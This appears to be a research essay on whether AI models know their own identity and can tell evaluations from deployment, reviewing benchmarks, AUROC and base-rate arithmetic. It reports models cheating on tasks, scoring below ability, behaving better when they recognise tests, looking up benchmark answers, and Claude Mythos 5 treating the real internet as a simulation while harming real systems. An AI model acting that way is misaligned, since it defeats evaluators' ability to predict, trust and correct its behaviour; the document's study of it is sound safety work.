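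Recent models also underestimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 rated itself about level with Claude Haiku 5.5, but it is one of the top two models on the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Its estimate was badly wrong as a comparison between models, which is what the index measures. A modest view of Fable's usefulness at work may still be fair, because Hong also gave six models, including Fable 5.2, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of employees.

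In the last part of the experiment, the models had free access to the web and could run code to test their own abilities, but they barely changed their self-models. Most of the change came when models worked out their knowledge cutoff and assumed they must be models released after that date.

Variengien finds this surprising because developers train these models on millions of very hard tasks and reward them for success. The models seem to have no memory of solving these tasks. He suggests that their self-models come less from their own behaviour than from outside evidence, such as pretraining text about earlier leading models.

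Whether a model *should* revise its self-estimate after testing itself depends on the tests. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be a small model or a top one, and it tries tasks that a top model solves 80% of the time and a small one 40% of the time. One success raises the probability that it is the top model from 50% to 67%, and five successes in a row raise it to 97%. But if it only writes a few easy programs, which both models would nearly always get right, it should change its estimate very little. To learn more, it would have to choose hard tasks, mark its own answers correctly and find out how often other systems solve the same tasks.

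### From a cutoff to a name

A model can use its training cutoff to narrow down which model it is, but this method has clear limits. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 has no system prompt. It correctly works out that its training data end in June 2026, then finds a page with the following facts about five of Anthropic's models.

| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | Could it be this model? |
|---|---|---|---|
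| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | Late July 2026 | May 2026 | Only if the cutoff is slightly off |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | June 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | June 2026 | Yes |

Fable 5 came out too early to have been trained on text from the end of June. The release dates leave four candidates, and the stated cutoffs make Opus 5 unlikely. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 have the same stated cutoff, so the model can't choose between them on this evidence. It also can't tell Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2, because they came out on the same day and Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable.

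Now suppose Fable 5.2 finds a copy of the page from October 2026, which omits the two November releases. Fable 5.1 is the only model listed with a June cutoff, so Fable 5.2 concludes that it is Fable 5.1. Before the search it knew only that it was some Claude model, and now it has a false belief about which one. It could avoid this mistake by comparing the page's date with today's date and allowing for models released in between.

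Misjudging the training cutoff causes a similar problem. Training data contains less text about recent months, so the model might place its cutoff too early, in January, and the matching entry would then be Fable 5.

The method is weaker still for developers with long or irregular gaps between cutoff and release. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) lists both dates for various models. Grok 4.3 came out about four months after its cutoff, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about 16 months after. A model with a January 2025 cutoff that knew only that the gap could be anywhere from four to 16 months would have to consider everything its developer released between May 2025 and May 2026. The list gives no cutoff for some models, such as Tencent's Hy3, because the company has not published one.

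Published samples of each candidate's writing would probably not help the model choose, since Bai and colleagues found that models rarely recognise their own text. Technical details of the session can provide clues, but these vary with the setting. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, sphelps compared Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude web app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that the model's inferences about itself hardly overlapped. The model based one inference, about which version of Linux had come out since its cutoff, on a single version number, and recommended checking that inference against an outside source.

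A record from the service running the model would be better evidence, provided the record is genuine. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Mirror Test* (2026) describes an experiment in which a largely automated website showed models a forged routing record naming a different model. Over three sessions each, GPT-6 Sol always accepted that it was DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always kept their correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro also cited system instructions to support its answer, although the testers had sent none. Three sessions per model are only anecdotal evidence, but they illustrate why a model's willingness to accept outside evidence is useful only if the model can also check the source.

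### What search can repair

Search is best at correcting a model's outdated beliefs about the date and about other AI systems, provided the model uses it. Providers could make search automatic for questions about current models, because the answers go out of date within weeks. The Tow Center argues that a chatbot is defective if its company advertises live search but the chatbot fails to use it on a plain question about current events. In its view, users should not have to guess when a chatbot is relying on old information.

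Training could also prepare models for what they will find. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposed telling models during training that their knowledge will one day be months old. Search results would then surprise them about as much as the news would surprise someone who had spent those months in a cave. In the screenshot example, this would raise the model's initial estimate of the probability that the year is 2025, without making it trust the screenshots more.

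A correct line in the system prompt is a more reliable source for a model's own name than any search. It also makes searching more useful, because the model can then pick out the pages that list its own benchmark results or known faults. Repeating Variengien's web experiment with the right name in the prompt would help show why Fable 5.2 underestimated its score. If its estimate became accurate, the main obstacle would have been recognizing which pages were about itself. If its estimate stayed low after it had read its own score, the obstacle would be updating its belief.

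## Can a model tell deployment from testing, and what do its errors do to evaluations?

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards, assuming that it behaves the same way in both settings. A model that recognises a test can behave differently, which makes the prediction unreliable even if the testers record its behaviour perfectly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and in 1% of those it believes are tests. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests.

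| Setting | Tasks it takes for tests | Tasks it takes for real | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 80% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Real use | 10% | 90% | 9.1% |

The evaluation would put the shortcut rate at less than a third of its true value. If the agent took shortcuts equally often whether or not it believed it was being tested, recognising the test would not affect the measured rate. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property *evaluation invariance*.

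Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly in a test because it has worked out that a simulation has no consequences. It may also deliberately score below its ability. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* lists evaluation awareness, poor coverage and unrepresentative scenarios among the reasons ordinary evaluations may predict behavior in deployment poorly.

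### Recalling, inferring and saying so

Studies of evaluation awareness often merge three different things.

| What the model does | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls a fact about itself | It answers that it is Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic | They ask it about itself |
| Infers its situation from the context | It sees that a task comes with a mark scheme and concludes that somebody is testing it | They show it transcripts and ask which are tests |
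| Says so | It writes "this may be a test" in its reasoning | They search its output for such remarks |

A model can notice a mark scheme without knowing its own name or version, and without mentioning the scheme in its output. Memory sometimes helps a model infer that it is being tested, for example when it remembers a question from a published benchmark. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that evaluation awareness may be a collection of partly related phenomena rather than one property that a model has or lacks.

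### From a stray remark to a benchmark

The first report was an anecdote from 2024, when Anthropic described how Claude 3 Opus, during a retrieval task, speculated that a prompt was there as a joke "or to test if I was paying attention". That year Laine and colleagues also published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests whether models know facts about themselves and their circumstances. According to Li and colleagues, it covers seven components of situational awareness, and for one of them models must say whether short excerpts come from an evaluation or from deployment.

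In 2025 Needham and colleagues built a larger benchmark for this one ability. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and had nine leading models classify them. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model gives three tests scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real conversations scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The test has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a test and a real conversation, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

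Only the order of the scores matters. Asking "Is this a test?" may make a model more suspicious of everything it sees, but an equal rise in suspicion leaves the order unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is partial, because the question could raise suspicion of some real conversations more than others.

Models began to comment on tests without being asked. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

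Such remarks can increase even when a developer does nothing to encourage them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written with Apollo Research, traces them through part of the training of the OpenAI model o3. This part was aimed only at ability and included no alignment tasks, yet the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not started to call everything an alignment test.

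### Scores in 2026

EvalDetectBench, from September 2026, updates the approach of Needham and colleagues with newer material. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the exchange is part of a real workflow or an assessment. The transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate an evaluation.

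| Developer | Model and AUROC |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.76; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.88; Claude Opus 4.6: 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.78; GPT-5.1: 0.80; GPT-5.4: 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.76; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.87 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba | One open model each: 0.78 to 0.81 |

Newer models did better than older ones at each of the three American companies. Anthropic had the largest gain, which partly reflects model size, because Haiku is a smaller tier than Opus. The 12 models came out between April 2025 and March 2026, so the table probably understates what the latest models can do. The table also doesn't measure how much models have improved since Needham and colleagues' study, because that study used different transcripts and questions.

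The choice of questions has a large effect on scores. Needham and colleagues picked five that gave good results with GPT-4.1 for their cost, and put the same five to every model. Li and colleagues instead searched a list of 20 for the set that worked best with each model. Three of the six leading models gained nothing from this, while the others gained up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the lowest and highest scores in the table. One question that the search selected for five of the models did no better than chance with GPT-5.4. Prompts that bring out the ability in one model family therefore do not reliably bring it out in another, and a tester who uses one fixed set may underestimate a model because the questions don't suit it.

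The wording of a question can reverse a model's answer. GPT-5.4 nearly always said a benchmark when asked where a set of software tasks came from, but when asked about the motivation behind the same tasks, it nearly always said that somebody wanted practical work done. Models also weigh the same clue differently. One transcript included a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and a note that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as decisive evidence of a test, but GPT-5.4 reasoned that real workplaces review work too.

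The scores also depend on which model wrote the replies in the real conversations. Every model judged the replies by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like deployment, mainly because of their style. Which model wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, and ideally it would account for none. A benchmark that drew most of its real conversations from Claude would make every model look better at spotting tests.

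In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from near-zero evaluation awareness to almost the American level within months. The article's example is a remark in the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro that a scenario was probably fictional. But the four Chinese models in EvalDetectBench, all from March 2026 or earlier, could already tell tests from real use about as well as GPT-5.1 when asked. If the reported rise is based on counts of unprompted remarks, it may reflect a change in what models write more than in what they can recognise.

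### Recognition without a remark

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured both when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, a report on the model's testing.

| Model | Mentioned being tested | Picked the test from a pair of conversations | Recognised a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
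| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

A developer who counted only remarks would have concluded that the newest model was the least aware of being tested, although it was the best at recognising tests. The figure in the last column can mislead, because a model can raise it by labelling more conversations as tests, including real ones. The paired choice, where guessing gives 50%, doesn't have this problem.

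Li and colleagues treat a model's answers to direct questions as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. But this holds only if the model answers honestly, and they say nobody has checked whether it does.

A third method uses the model's internal activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction they could use to score other prompts. At the best layer, these scores separated real user prompts from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

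They then gave each model 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each, and had GPT-5.4 grade the output for signs that the model knew it was being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no such signs. Across all models and layers, the correlation between the internal score and the grade stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. That comparison is more informative than the size of the correlation, because so few answers mention a test that even a perfect internal signal could reach only about 0.4 in the model that mentioned tests most often.

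The internal signal may partly reflect style, since real users' chat messages are written differently from benchmark questions. But it has some bearing on what models write. When Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's internal activity towards the evaluation side, the model mentioned being tested more often.

The study also examined the open Olmo models at several stages of training. The base models already separated test prompts from ordinary-use prompts, and the first stage of post-training sharpened the distinction. A model can therefore acquire some of this ability before it has been given a name.

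### The evaluator that gave no assessment

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because its outputs mentioned being tested so often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 confirms this and identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research. Apollo received one early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. In preliminary tests, it found no flagrant misalignment but frequent mentions of being tested.

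Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It gave no formal assessment because of the remarks and the long time it expected those experiments to take. Apollo and Anthropic warned readers in a joint statement not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. The clean preliminary result didn't count in the model's favour, because a model that behaves well only in tests could also have produced it.

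The UK institute found remarks about being tested in only 2.3% of its conversations with an early version of the same model. The two organisations used different scenarios, so the rate of such remarks depends as much on the test as on the model. Developers can therefore use the rate to find unrealistic tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentioned being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to make a model break its rules. The report adds that a lack of remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

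Such remarks are very rare in real traffic. OpenAI found *metagaming* in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. Metagaming is broader than suspecting a test and includes any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as described.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which models that reasoned explicitly about being tested took fewer covert actions, and took more covert actions when researchers removed this reasoning. In those experiments, recognising the test made the models look safer than they were.

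OpenAI has found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real-world use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Because these models recognized the test but misidentified its purpose, the evaluation overstated how badly they would behave in real use.

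An early result for Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when one added line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

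The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's line also hints at what the benchmark measures and could have worked for that reason. Newer models may also respond more strongly to the mere fact of being tested. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, so it doesn't settle the question.

Anthropic's measurements suggest that recognizing a test increasingly influences what models do. The company uses interpretability tools to look for signs that a model internally treats a situation as a test, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. According to cheema, a score of 6 or more means the recognition is connected to a concrete choice the model made.

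| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

But cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognition changed the model's behaviour. A reader who learns that recognition shaped choices in 43% of audits still can't tell whether to trust the model more or less.

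### How wrong beliefs about status distort evaluations

A model's mistakes about its own status can affect an evaluation in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Possible distortion | What researchers have shown | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| An oddity looks like a sign of a test | Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test when a database was empty or a theorem was false | An unexpected date or an unfamiliar model name often has the same effect |
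| A wrong self-name counts as low awareness | Some models name the wrong model or maker | This has changed the ranking of models in published comparisons |
| A model knows a test from the web | Claude Opus 4.6 recognised published tests | This has changed the results of safety evaluations |
| Real use looks like a test | Claude Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation | This is common in ordinary use |

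Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes training tasks that were broken by accident. When the model had to use a database that nobody had set up, it wrote that this might be a test scenario. When it had to prove a theorem that it believed was false, it raised the possibility that the task was meant to check whether it would notice. A date a year later than a model expects, or the name of a model missing from its training data, could look like the same kind of mistake. The closest real example is Gemini 3, which treated genuine evidence of the year as fake, but nobody has published a controlled experiment. Testers could easily run one by giving a model the same task with an expected date, a later date and no date, and comparing how often it suspects a test.

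If the conjecture is right, testers could unintentionally make a model suspicious. An old date left in a prompt could do this, but so could a correct date if the model assumes no time has passed since its training cutoff.

A wrong self-name makes a benchmark score hard to interpret when the score combines recall and inference. Suppose that one model names itself correctly 20% of the time and recognises 90% of tests, while another does the reverse. Both average 55%, although only the first can reliably tell when it is being tested. One false name can also lead to several wrong answers, since models given another model's name tend to change their stated knowledge cutoff to match. A reader might conclude from the low total that the model knows little about its circumstances, when its system prompt may simply have omitted its name.

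Published descriptions of tests have a better-documented effect. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and obtained its answers. Answers to public benchmarks leak into papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model with a search tool can find them, and a high score obtained that way does not measure skill at browsing.

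Opus 4.6 also associated certain prompts with a published safety experiment. In a 2024 paper, Greenblatt and colleagues described a scenario in which Anthropic had a fictional corporate partner, Jones Foods, and the model had instructions to play down animal welfare. Anthropic gave an early version of Opus 4.6 a prompt in the same format without those instructions, and the model sometimes referred to them anyway. The final version did this far less often. But when Anthropic used another model to describe the final version's internal activity in words, the descriptions still mentioned Jones Foods and December 2024, the month the paper came out.

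This is good evidence that material about tests gets into models and stays there without appearing in their answers. The evidence is slightly weakened because Anthropic made the describing model from an early version of Opus 4.6, which could have supplied the association itself. It also doesn't show that the final model behaved differently because of this material.

In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers filter descriptions of specific evaluations and oversight methods out of pretraining data. Cam says the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and that experiments are still under way. Filtering could stop a model from recalling a particular test, but it would not stop it from noticing a mark scheme or an empty database.

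Another approach is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes real conversations with a recent model, removes details that identify users, and uses the conversations to simulate the new model's deployment. A model could still recognize these tests from facts about status, though this too is conjecture. An old conversation may contain an old date, the name of an earlier model, or replies in another model's style. Li and colleagues found that style is hard to remove. The original writer still affected the scores after another model had rewritten the last nine messages.

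### Taking real use for a test

Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. Pierucci and colleagues recount that Anthropic investigated several evaluations in 2026 in which testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulated cybersecurity environment without internet access. A configuration error let the models reach other organisations' real systems. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Another model decided that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. Anthropic described this as reasoning biased towards a conclusion that let the model continue with its task.

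The testers had given the models false information about their status, so the models' initial mistake of believing they were in a simulation was reasonable. But they didn't revise that belief properly when the evidence changed, and they took harmful actions against real systems. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not reliably stop them. Anthropic therefore warned against inferring a model's beliefs only from its written reasoning. The belief in a simulation may have caused the behaviour or been closer to an excuse for it.

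### How often a suspicion is right

If tests are rare, even a model that is good at recognising them will usually be wrong when it suspects one. Suppose 1% of conversations are tests, and a model flags 90% of tests and 10% of real conversations as tests. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 tests and 990 of the 9,900 real conversations, so only about 8% of its 1,080 flags are right.

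| Share of conversations that are tests | Correct flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 55% | 4,950 | 450 | 92% |

In EvalDetectBench, 55% of the transcripts are tests. If only 1% of conversations in deployment are tests, a model whose test flags are right 92% of the time on the benchmark could be right only 8% of the time in deployment, with the same ability to tell tests from real conversations. AUROC doesn't show this drop because it doesn't depend on how common tests are. For half of its flags to be right at the 1% rate, the model would have to flag fewer than 1% of real conversations.

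A model that mentions a test only when the signs are strong can be much more reliable. Suppose it does so in 20% of tests and 0.02% of real conversations. If tests are again 1% of the total, then in 10,000 conversations it makes about 20 correct remarks and two false ones, so about 91% of its remarks are right. It also leaves four out of five tests unmentioned. This is one reason counts of spontaneous remarks and answers to direct questions can give such different impressions of the same model.

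Several independent clues together can also make a test likely, even when tests are rare. A clue that is nine times as common in tests as in real use, like the flag in the example, raises the probability of a test from 1% to 8%. A second such clue raises it to 45%, and a third to 88%. Long agentic tasks give a model more chances to find clues, which may be why Needham and colleagues found the highest scores on those tasks.

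A model's beliefs about its own status may also affect how likely it thinks a test is before it sees any clues. A model that assumes today's date is its training cutoff may infer that its developer hasn't released it yet, as GPT-5 did when it ruled itself out as the author of a text. Before release, nearly every conversation is training or a test. A clue that is nine times as likely to appear in a test as in deployment would raise a 50% chance of a test to 90%, but would raise a 1% chance to only about 8%. A mistake about the date could therefore make a deployed model too quick to suspect a test. Nobody has yet tested whether models reason like this.

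### Is poor self-knowledge reassuring?

A model's ignorance of its own status is arguably reassuring. Ngo and colleagues worry that a model could misbehave only where nobody will notice, but that strategy depends on predicting oversight accurately. A model that mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests would behave as if observed in that 10%. A model that misjudges the purpose of a test would also be poor at showing testers what they want to see. None of the samples of metagaming that OpenAI confirmed in real traffic showed that the model knew it was deployed.

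But most of this reassurance depends on models confusing tests with real use, and a model's ignorance of its name or version is poor evidence that it does so, because the clues that reveal a test are usually in the task. The Olmo base models had no settled name, yet their internal activity already distinguished test questions from real ones. Recent Claude models often can't say which version they are, yet Claude Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, which had the highest score for internal test awareness in Anthropic's audits.

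A model can also recognise a test and get the details wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was in an evaluation but attributed it to another organisation, such as Redwood Research. According to OpenAI, o3 used "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation, so GPT-5's apparent mistake may partly reflect a similar use of the word. GPT-5 would have answered a question about who was running the test incorrectly, but it recognised that it was being tested, which matters most for the validity of the result.

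Mistaking deployment for a test makes a model more careful if it tries to do well in tests, but less careful if it treats tests as having no consequences, as the Mythos 5 case suggests. An operator can easily remove a model's ignorance of a name or date by supplying both in one line of the system prompt. A developer who relied on that ignorance as a safeguard would lose it as soon as somebody deployed the model with an ordinary prompt.
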